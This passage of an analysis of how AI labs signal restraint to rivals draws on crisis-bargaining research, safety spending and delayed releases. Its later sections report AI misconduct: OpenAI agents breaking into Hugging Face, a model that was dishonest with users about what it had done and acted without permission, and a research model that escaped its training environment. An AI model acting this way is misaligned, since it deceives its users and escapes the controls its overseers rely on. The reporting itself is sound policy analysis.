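The thesis also found the different operations equally effective, but Post later revised that finding. *Flying to Fail* (Post 2019) examined 210 cases of compellence, meaning threats intended to make a target do something rather than refrain from it. Threats backed by aircraft succeeded less often than threats backed by ships or ground troops. Post argues that air operations cost less, do less political harm to the government using them, are less likely to lead to a clash and barely change the balance of power. Because air power is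 weaker in all four ways, we can't tell from its poor record which of them matters.

Slantchev's model explains why these effects are so hard to pull apart in military data. Fearon had doubted that the money spent on mobilization was enough to reveal much. Slantchev replied that a state which is readier for war has less reason to back down. Let *v* be the value of the territory to a state, *c* the cost of a war, *m* the forces it has mobilized and *n* those of its opponent. If striking first brings no advantage, the state's chance of winning is *m*/(*m* + *n*), and once both sides have mobilized it prefers fighting to backing down when

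*v* × *m*/(*m* + *n*) > *c*

The money spent on *m* is gone whether the state fights or backs down, so it doesn't affect this choice, but the forces it bought do. Suppose that *v* is 10, *c* is 4 and *n* is 2. A state with one unit of forces would win a third of the time, and since a third of 10 is less than 4, it would back down. With two units it would win half the time, and since half of 10 is more than 4, it would fight. The second unit therefore ties the state's hands even if no voters care whether it backs down.

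In equilibrium, states that care little about the territory do not mobilize or go to war, those that care moderately mobilize and attack, and those that care most mobilize so heavily that the opponent gives up. The risk of war rises and then falls as the challenger's stake grows, so a researcher who looked for a steady relationship could miss the pattern. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* describes a continuing disagreement over whether military moves work by putting the sender's reputation at risk or by shifting the balance of power.

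Historical samples are also small. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that American threats lost credibility after the Cold War because drones, contractors and a volunteer army had made force cheap to use. By Chamberlain's count, such threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward. Sechser notes in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that the comparison rests on 19 cases. One of the successes is a nuclear ultimatum to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. When Sechser reclassified that case and two other doubtful ones, the Cold War rate fell to 27 percent.

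Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that is easy to carry out. The objection depends on distinguishing the cost of sending a signal, which filters out insincere senders, from a heavy cost of acting on it later, which instead gives the receiver a reason for doubt. The more a pause would hurt a lab, the more skeptical its rivals should be of its promise to pause.

### Do audiences punish a broken threat?

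Fearon's example of tying hands depends on a public that punishes leaders for backing down. Michael Tomz tested this in 2007 with surveys about hypothetical crises. In some versions the leader stayed out of the crisis, and in others the leader made a threat and then failed to carry it out. Respondents disapproved more of the leader who made the empty threat. Critics have since noted that this comparison mixes several complaints. Some people may dislike the inconsistency, while others may think the leader was foolish or belligerent to make the threat at all.

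A penalty can be too small to change behavior. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, observe that Tomz did not compare the political cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. If voters would punish a war more severely than an empty threat, the leader still has reason to back down. Similarly, a small penalty did not stop the opportunist lab from cheating in Case 1 of the two-lab game.

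Historians' evidence is less favorable. Quek reports that Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. The Cuban Missile Crisis should be a good case for the theory, because Kennedy made his demands on television. But Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, cite Trachtenberg's conclusion that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave little weight to American domestic politics. They also cite Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's conclusion that Khrushchev did not behave like someone who understood how much retreating would hurt Kennedy politically. A penalty that the other side does not notice may still keep a leader from backing down, but it cannot persuade the other side to give way.

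Takei and colleagues reply that historical cases give a skewed picture. If a government is known to face high audience costs, its opponents may concede before a crisis begins, so the crises historians study would tend to be those with low audience costs. They therefore ran an experiment on the side that receives threats. In October 2025, 1,404 American adults read about a foreign country in dispute with the United States over a military base. In some versions the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in the others the leader made no threat.

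The Americans had to guess whether that country's own citizens would approve of their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat, and the drop was about as large for a dictatorship as for a democracy. So people can recognize another side's audience costs when they are given the facts in a survey and asked how citizens would react, but Khrushchev had to weigh those costs unprompted, along with much else.

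### Promises to hold back

The evidence that a domestic public reliably punishes leaders who break promises of restraint is weak, as Yoder's doubts about reassurance would suggest. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, asked Americans about presidents who backed down from threats and presidents who broke promises. Respondents disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, and Quek found much the same in 2017. But when Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the experiment of Levy and colleagues in 2023, they did not find the same disapproval.

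Other countries might instead enforce a promise by refusing to believe the next one from a country that breaks it. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested this on 1,515 American adults recruited in May 2024. They read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments. Both groups read about the same buildup, so any difference between them comes from the broken commitment rather than from alarm at the weapons.

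For China, a rival of the United States, news of the broken commitment lowered the average by 0.40 points, and the share who expected to believe China's future commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an ally, the average fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the 5-point drop in the share of believers was too small to rule out chance. Observers seem to judge a broken commitment more harshly when a rival breaks it than when an ally does. This matters for AI labs because the observers they most need to persuade are their rivals.

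The punishment was limited. Takei also asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, wanted to work with the government concerned, and trusted that government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons on these questions showed a significant effect. Respondents believed the violator less, but they were not significantly less willing to work with it. Takei also did not test whether the risk of a damaged reputation makes a promise more believable in the first place, which a tied-hands signal requires.

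Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that strength makes a country's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a strong country can more easily break its word and take what it wants. It therefore needs a reputation for restraint. In their survey of Americans about a dispute with China, a bad record lowered belief in Chinese assurances by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Takei objects that the survey version with the bad record also showed China acting more aggressively, so the broken word alone may not explain the effect. If the argument carries over to AI, the leading lab will have the most trouble getting others to believe its promises.

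### Simulated and staged AI races

Two studies examine promises or rivalry in a race between AI developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary model, in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. Players meet in pairs and develop AI either safely, which is slower and costs more, or unsafely. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a winner that developed AI unsafely may lose everything in a disaster.

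When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the model has three zones. If the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent, players choose safety unprompted. If it is below about 33 percent, they race, and racing also gives them the higher total payoff. Between those limits, all players would be better off with safety, but each is tempted to race. Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses, so harm to outsiders would be a reason for caution at much lower risk.

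Before each race, players may agree to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A player who then cheats risks a punishment that slows its development. In much of the middle zone, the best strategy is to offer an agreement, keep it, punish cheats and race against anyone who refuses. Against this strategy, a player can't take advantage of the other side's caution by refusing, and can do so by signing and cheating only if it escapes punishment. When punishment is not very efficient, voluntary agreements reduce unsafe development in this zone more than punishment alone does. In the low-risk zone, the agreements leave players free to race openly.

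The result depends heavily on how much speed a punisher gives up to slow a cheat. In the favorable case, it gives up 0.3 of its own speed to reduce the cheat's by 1. In the unfavorable case, it gives up 1, which brings a safe developer to a standstill, and some players that sign and cheat survive. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution did the punishing. All of these results come from computation, with no human participants, and assume that somebody can detect a cheat and slow it down.

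In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race and analyzed the choices of 338 adults recruited online, 44 percent of them from South Africa. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step. An unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the company in front won a prize of 100. A winner that had made unsafe choices might lose all its earnings. If all its choices had been unsafe, the chance of losing them was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

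Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Participants made unsafe choices more often in a group added later, where the maximum risk was 10 percent.

The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis and is less robust than it sounds. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often when both sides had just played safe, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, in which those ahead were more inclined to continue.

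The link to the rival's conduct looks stronger. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. This link weakened in a regression that gave each pair its own baseline, and for participants who had just played safe it narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others from the start. Participants also had no way to make a promise or pay for a signal, so the experiment tests how people respond to a rival's conduct rather than to either kind of signal.

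### Which results could hold for a few AI companies?

The military findings apply least well to AI labs. A donation to safety researchers does not improve a lab's odds in a fight, and a lab has no arsenal to back its pledge. The success of nuclear alliances is therefore poor evidence that labs should prefer pledges to spending. Slantchev's reasoning applies more broadly, because any expensive act may also change what the sender will want to do later. For example, a lab that sells some of its chips to show restraint has fewer left to race with.

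The audience-cost experiments measure approval of presidents and other national leaders. Customers, employees and investors may also punish a company for breaking its word, but their reasons and methods differ from those of voters, so the experiments cannot show how large the penalty would be for a lab.

Quek's finding that receivers overlooked sunk costs does not depend on voters or armies, so it could well apply to companies. Apart from the MIT group, the participants in these experiments were mostly paid adults recruited online rather than students. People who run AI labs have far more at stake and know their industry, but that may not make them better at reading signals. Earlier work by Yarhi-Milo, cited by Takei and colleagues, found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A lab could spend heavily to reassure a competitor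 without changing the competitor's opinion.

Reputation should matter more among a few companies that deal with one another repeatedly than it did for survey respondents reading about a single buildup. When the same people negotiate a new pledge, they have a record of any earlier ones that were broken. Takei's results suggest that rivals would trust a new pledge less if the lab making it had broken one before, but would not necessarily refuse to work with that lab.

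Companies could also plausibly match a rival's last move, provided they can see it. Participants in the 2026 experiment saw their rival's latest choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, but labs can hide their training from one another.

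## What kind of signal is money spent on safety?

A lab that says it invests in safety may mean any of four things. It may have funded outside researchers, or it may employ its own safety researchers and set aside computing power for them. It may have helped pay for testing facilities that other labs can use. Or it may only have announced a future budget. Rivals should interpret these acts differently, because only money the lab has already spent is a sunk cost.

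A completed gift is the simplest case of a sunk cost, since the lab cannot take it back. The money spent on last month's salaries and computing time is gone too, but the lab still has the staff and the chips and can move them to other work. Testing facilities are harder to classify. CSET lists large investments in them under sunk costs, but a lab that owns a facility can sell it or use it to test its own products. To sink the whole cost, the lab would have to give the facility to an independent body.

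An announced budget, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its computing power for safety research, is at most a tied-hands signal unless the lab has signed a contract it cannot cancel. The announcement itself does not sink any costs.

### Gifts to outside researchers

The labs' main joint gift is the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models and ways to test for them. The fund began in October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all four have supported the fund alongside several philanthropists. The fund totals a little over $10 million. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had together received more than $5 million. In one,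 Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

The $10 million is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If Anthropic had supplied the whole $10 million, the gift would have equaled 2.3 percent of its computing bill for 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending that much on computing about every two hours. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, puts the company's reported revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.8 billion, and $10 million is 0.2 percent of that. An opportunist lab would gladly pay so little to look trustworthy, so the fund is a real sunk cost but doesn't distinguish trustworthy labs from opportunists.

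Labs also make grants of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network that studies AI's effects on children, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The research teams control their conclusions and can publish negative findings, which makes the grant less useful to OpenAI as publicity. But the grant funds research on child safety rather than on controlling powerful AI, so a rival learns little from it about whether OpenAI would honor a slowdown.

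Labs don't pay for some of the outside scrutiny they receive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The grant is more than three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI took a risk by letting investigators in, but the grant isn't a costly signal from OpenAI because Coefficient Giving paid for it.

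The same problem will arise if people who got rich from AI start giving on a large scale. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Even if much of that money went to safety research, the shareholders and employees who gave it would bear the cost, so the gifts would be stronger evidence about the donors than about their companies.

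### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more to give. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of its assets. Almost all of this went to community groups rather than safety researchers, with $40.5 million granted to 208 groups in December 2025, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

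*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Foundation pledged to give much more. OpenAI wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion", or at least 0.6 percent of its assets, over the following year in disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentions a further target of $25 billion, or 15 percent of the assets, for resilience and disease research "in the years ahead", but gives no date.

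The Foundation has at least begun to turn this promise into a sunk cost. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). The money paid out is sunk, while the rest of the approved grants are an installment cost if the recipients can hold the Foundation to them and still a promise if they can't.

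Little of the money the Foundation has described publicly is for making AI models safe. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes another $125 million for health data. Zaremba reports that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million for AI resilience, which covers pandemics, cybersecurity, young people and model safety. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million. The Foundation could have kept its $1 billion promise without funding any model safety research, so the promise could not tie its hands on model safety.

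The Foundation is also separate from the company it controls. It can pay for grants out of its shares without taking money or chips away from model training. From these grants, a rival therefore learns something about the priorities of OpenAI's owners, but much less about what the company would give up for safety.

### Staff and computing power

Labs spend much more on safety internally. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic also uses computing power to run its models for customers. If research and development accounted for half of the nearly $10 billion the company spent on computing that quarter, safety work would have cost about $300 million, or 30 times the AI Safety Fund.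 But the estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the figures would probably shift if labs agreed to slow down together.

OpenAI has disclosed that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure and Anthropic's 6 percent don't show which company cares more about safety, because OpenAI's overhead is added to the computing used for other work, while Anthropic's figure is a share of a research budget. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also had reasons of its own to watch its agents more closely.

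Safety's estimated share of staff is similarly small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the column put the number of people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, so the average doesn't show the differences between labs that a rival would most want to know about. It's also unclear who counts as a safety worker, and a full-time count leaves out engineers who work on safety part-time.

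### When the money comes back

These totals overstate what safety costs a lab, because labs recover some of the money. Besides making models easier to sell, safety work can please regulators and help with hiring. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers. One was Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic after criticizing OpenAI's focus on "shiny products".

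Any sensible lab would therefore spend something on safety even if no rival were watching. Only spending beyond what its commercial interests require can signal cooperation, and nobody outside the lab knows how much that is. Anthropic's 6 percent might be far more than that amount, or it might be less.

Whether a return on safety spending spoils the signal depends on what the lab has to do to get it. In Case 2 of the two-lab game, being trusted was worth 4 to the opportunist and 7 to the cooperative lab, so a sunk cost between 4 and 7 separated them. Now suppose a lab gets back 3 of whatever it spends on safety.

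| How the lab gets 3 back | Spending that separates the two types |
|---|---|
| It gets nothing back | Between 4 and 7 |
| It gets 3 back whatever it does later | Between 7 and 10 |
| It gets 3 back only if it keeps its word | Between 4 and 10 |

If the return is guaranteed, a lab that spends 6 pays only 3 after the return, which the opportunist is also willing to pay. The lab can still prove its good faith, but it has to spend more, and its rival has to know roughly how much the lab will get back. If the return depends on good conduct, the spending is a reducible cost, and the signal becomes cheaper only for the honest lab. A cooperative lab that spends 6 gets 3 back, while an opportunist that spends 6 and then cheats gets nothing back and ends up with 10, less than the 12 it would have earned by racing openly.

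In Case 1, a return that depends on good conduct works like a penalty for reneging. It can't reveal a lab's type, but a return above 6 would make the opportunist keep its promise.

Better products are mostly a guaranteed return, so an opportunist can benefit from them too. The benefit to recruitment depends more on how the lab behaves. Researchers who left one lab over safety may leave another for the same reason, so a lab that breaks its promises could lose the people its spending attracted. But these researchers may care about different promises than rivals do, and might stay at a lab that treats its safety team well but still races.

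Spending on tools for verifying a slowdown comes closest to a pure reducible cost. The tools are most valuable if labs slow down, so a lab that builds them and then races has wasted much of its money, like the person in Quek's example who packs their bags and then stays.

### What the mix can reveal

Even if a rival can learn little from a lab's total safety spending, it can learn something from how the lab divides the money. Research kept in house may improve only the lab's own models, while published research also helps competitors. An opportunist trying to get ahead should mind helping them more than a cooperative lab does. The cooperative lab may even benefit, because an accident at a competitor could hurt everyone. Publishing therefore hurts the opportunist more, as Spence's condition requires.

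Publishing safety research is still imperfect evidence that a lab is willing to cooperate. An opportunistic lab may also publish to help prevent a competitor's accident, if only because an accident could bring stricter rules for the whole industry. It can choose to publish the work that rivals would find least useful. And a cooperative lab might withhold a safety method that would also make models more capable, so secrecy does not prove bad faith.

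What a lab gives up to make room for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. The lab reaches new capabilities later if it takes the extra computing power for safety from capability research, but not if it takes it from customers.

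In Gan's baseline simulations, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. A rival that mainly fears a catastrophe should therefore welcome either approach. A rival that fears being overtaken gets little reassurance from a lab that takes computing power only from customers and continues its capability research at full speed. An opportunistic lab would rather take the power from customers because it can then keep its place in the race.

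Gan finds that, under the fixed-share rules tested, a lab loses little by committing to safety spending before it knows which methods will work. This weakens the objection a lab might raise that it can't promise a fixed share so early. Gan makes an exception for safety work that also advances capability. The private returns from such work are a problem here too, since a promise to spend more on it could speed up the race.

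### What rivals can see

Gifts are the easiest kind of spending to check, because the recipients can confirm that the money arrived. But the Forum names the AI Safety Fund's funders and its total without saying how much each company gave, so outsiders can't tell a generous lab from a stingy one. Charities' tax filings also arrive late. The OpenAI Foundation's accounts for the end of 2025, for example, didn't become news until December 2026.

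Job advertisements give a more current view of a lab's priorities. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. But a lab can advertise for a safety researcher without ever filling the job.

Company accounts are more credible because securities law punishes false statements in them. Anthropic has filed its prospectus for a share listing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), so its rivals can now read its finances. But accounting rules do not require companies to report safety spending separately.

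A lab's computing power is largely hidden from rivals unless the lab reports it. Anthropic, however, calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures. Until they do, rivals have only the company's own estimate.

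Even an honest evaluator would need to decide what counts as safety work. Rosenstock calls how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show its "fakeability", and a lab can easily fake a safety budget by relabeling other spending as safety spending. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to reframe their work if a rule limits capability research. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. A lab under such a rule could lose credit for some real safety work, but rivals could put more trust in the work that still counted.

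Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing, describe every job, and publish the share used for each kind of work. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead. In their example, a lab that slows down cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power, a change too large for that error to hide. But the error could be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported, so the logs would be much more useful for confirming a deep cut in capability research than a modest rise in safety spending.

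## What kind of signal is a delayed release or training run?

A lab can also try to show restraint by delaying a release. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In between, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and found that many people wanted such a product. In a 2023 CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described Anthropic's wait as a costly signal. They argued that by holding Claude back until another company had released something similarly capable, Anthropic showed it wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. They classed what Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

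A delayed release does not quite fit Quek's definition of an installment cost, which requires that the sender bear the cost later whatever it does. Anthropic could have released Claude on any day of the delay and stopped its losses, so it was not committed to losing the next month's revenue. Once the delay was over, Anthropic could not recover the revenue it had lost, which makes a finished delay a sunk cost. Some of the damage may arrive later, though. If someone signed up for ChatGPT in December 2022, would have preferred Claude, and never switches, Anthropic goes on losing that customer's fees for years, and that part of the loss is an installment cost.

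If a lab announces that it will never release a model until a competitor has released an equally capable one, it is making a promise. The lab can avoid every future delay by dropping this rule, so a rival should count only the delays the lab has already completed as sunk costs.

The meaning of a completed delay depends on what the lab expected to lose by waiting. In mid-2022 nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would be, so Anthropic may have greatly underestimated what it was giving up. It knew more after ChatGPT's launch and still waited over three months, but it was a young company without a consumer product and may have needed that time to build one.

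### GPT-4 and a quarrel on OpenAI's board

CSET compared Claude's delayed release with GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described the model's dangers and its own efforts to reduce them. CSET found that researchers had received the card well, but that it was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier overshadowed it.

OpenAI had also waited. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on the same day in March that Anthropic released Claude. But OpenAI had been running ChatGPT on an older model since November, so holding GPT-4 back did not keep the company out of the market. Two labs can therefore give up very different amounts by delaying for a similar length of time.

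Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out in October 2023. In November, The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner that the paper seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues, Altman called the paper dangerous to OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time. Toner defended it as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of AI developers. OpenAI's leaders discussed whether Toner should leave the board. That same November, the board dismissed Altman for a lack of candor, Altman returned within days, and Toner left. Toner later accused Altman of misleading other directors to force Toner out. Altman's side denied trying to manipulate the board.

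The quarrel suggests that Altman took such interpretations seriously and had a regulator in mind as the audience, rather than a rival. A lab that wants outsiders to trust it has reason to contest how they interpret its actions, and a board member's interpretation carries unusual weight. The quarrel had more than one cause, however, and does not show whether CSET interpreted the two labs correctly.

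### What a lab gives up by waiting

A new model earns its developer the most while it is better than anything competitors sell. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a new model would earn a lab $100 million a week more than the one it replaces, and that a competitor will overtake it ten weeks after its planned release. If the lab delays by six weeks, it keeps only four weeks of that advantage and loses $600 million. If the competitor also delays by six weeks, the lab still gets its full ten weeks and loses little. A cooperative lab would therefore gladly wait if others did, but may be reluctant to go first.

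In one respect a delay is a better signal than a gift, because an opportunist minds losing a lead more than a cooperative lab does, as in Kydd's model. That difference disappears when the delay doesn't threaten the lead. If a lab waits six weeks and no rival could catch up in that time, it loses some revenue but keeps its lead.

It also matters what the lab delays. A lab that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model internally, including to write code and run experiments for the next one. Postponing a training run delays the model's sales, its internal use and any later work that builds on it. A rival worried about losing customers will welcome either delay, but one that fears being overtaken should give much more weight to a postponed training run.

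A lab that postpones a training run loses mostly time, because it can use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments. If Anthropic had set aside a tenth of its nearly $10 billion quarterly computing bill for a new run, a six-week delay would free about $460 million worth of computing for those uses.

Many delays happen for reasons other than restraint. A lab may be short of chips, its product may be unfinished, a government may have asked it to wait, or its lawyers may fear a lawsuit. An opportunistic lab would wait for these reasons too. As with spending on safety, only the part of a delay beyond what serves the lab's own interests can show a rival that the lab is cooperative.

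### Models that the labs kept back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Its Project Glasswing program gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The public got access to a model of the same class about two months later, on June 9, when the company released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

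Some evidence supported the stated reason. In a June review, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them. That lead also made waiting less risky, since a company seven months ahead in one skill can hold its model back for two months without much fear that a competitor will match it there. Large models are also expensive to run, so a lab with too few chips would want to limit access even to a harmless one. And a lab that restricts a model as too dangerous for the public also advertises how capable the model is.

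On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that the company cancelled the release because the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

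The cost of this decision was the extra profit that GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned until something better replaced it. The cost of training doesn't count, because OpenAI had already spent that money whether or not it released the model. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the loss was probably real. It was also short-lived, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

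An opportunist might well have made the same choice. Businesses want to know what their AI agents did and need them to stay within their instructions, so a model that fails at both is a poor product as well as an unsafe one. Releasing it could also have brought lawsuits in the summer of 2026, when agents' misbehavior was in the news. The episode is decent evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back for a rival's sake, since the company said it would turn to making future, more capable models safer.

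### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI also interrupted work unrelated to a release date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an early case. Staff had been trying out a model trained for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and then restored access for limited use.

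A larger slowdown followed in August. OpenAI announced on the 7th that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling hazardous capabilities. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

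OpenAI gave the details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI tried smaller ones and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many other jobs involving Astra were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

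OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The immediate loss of revenue may have been small. The Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, reports that executives had not estimated how long a delay the new safety procedures would cause.

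OpenAI did pause, but it had strong reasons of its own to do so. Its agents had broken into another firm's computers, so it had to secure its systems whatever it thought of its rivals, and California sued it over the attack in November. According to 杨, Altman attributed the slowdown to a series of research findings in which the models were misaligned to varying degrees, not to one decisive event. The Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards for a model at the critical level during development, not only before release, so part of what seemed a new sacrifice was something OpenAI had already promised to do.

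Some outsiders doubted even the stated reason. 刘 reports online commenters asking whether labs might routinely use "paused for safety" to explain failed training runs, since outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. They also asked what evidence outsiders could see that the repairs had worked. Investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time. Its revenue had risen 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter. Poor growth could make a pause look like an excuse, but it also made pausing riskier, because a company that is behind has more to lose from a delay.

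A rival can learn more from how OpenAI resumed work than from the two-week pause itself. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after restarting smaller ones, which went beyond repairing what had broken. It also moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, which delayed some capability research further. An opportunist that wanted only to limit its legal exposure would have had little reason to choose that order.

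OpenAI paused again a month later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause, in the training of OpenAI's most powerful models, to a September 20 incident in which an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. Repeated pauses after accidents show that OpenAI reacts to danger in its own systems, but a rival would learn more from a pause that no accident forced.

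### The share offering that OpenAI put off

On September 12 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said the company had "a lot of stuff to do", including what safety and alignment would require, and that it would be an "ill-advised moment" for an offering (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Delaying fundraising can be a serious sacrifice for an AI lab. Anthropic's November offering raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, so $81 billion would have covered more than six quarters of losses at that rate.

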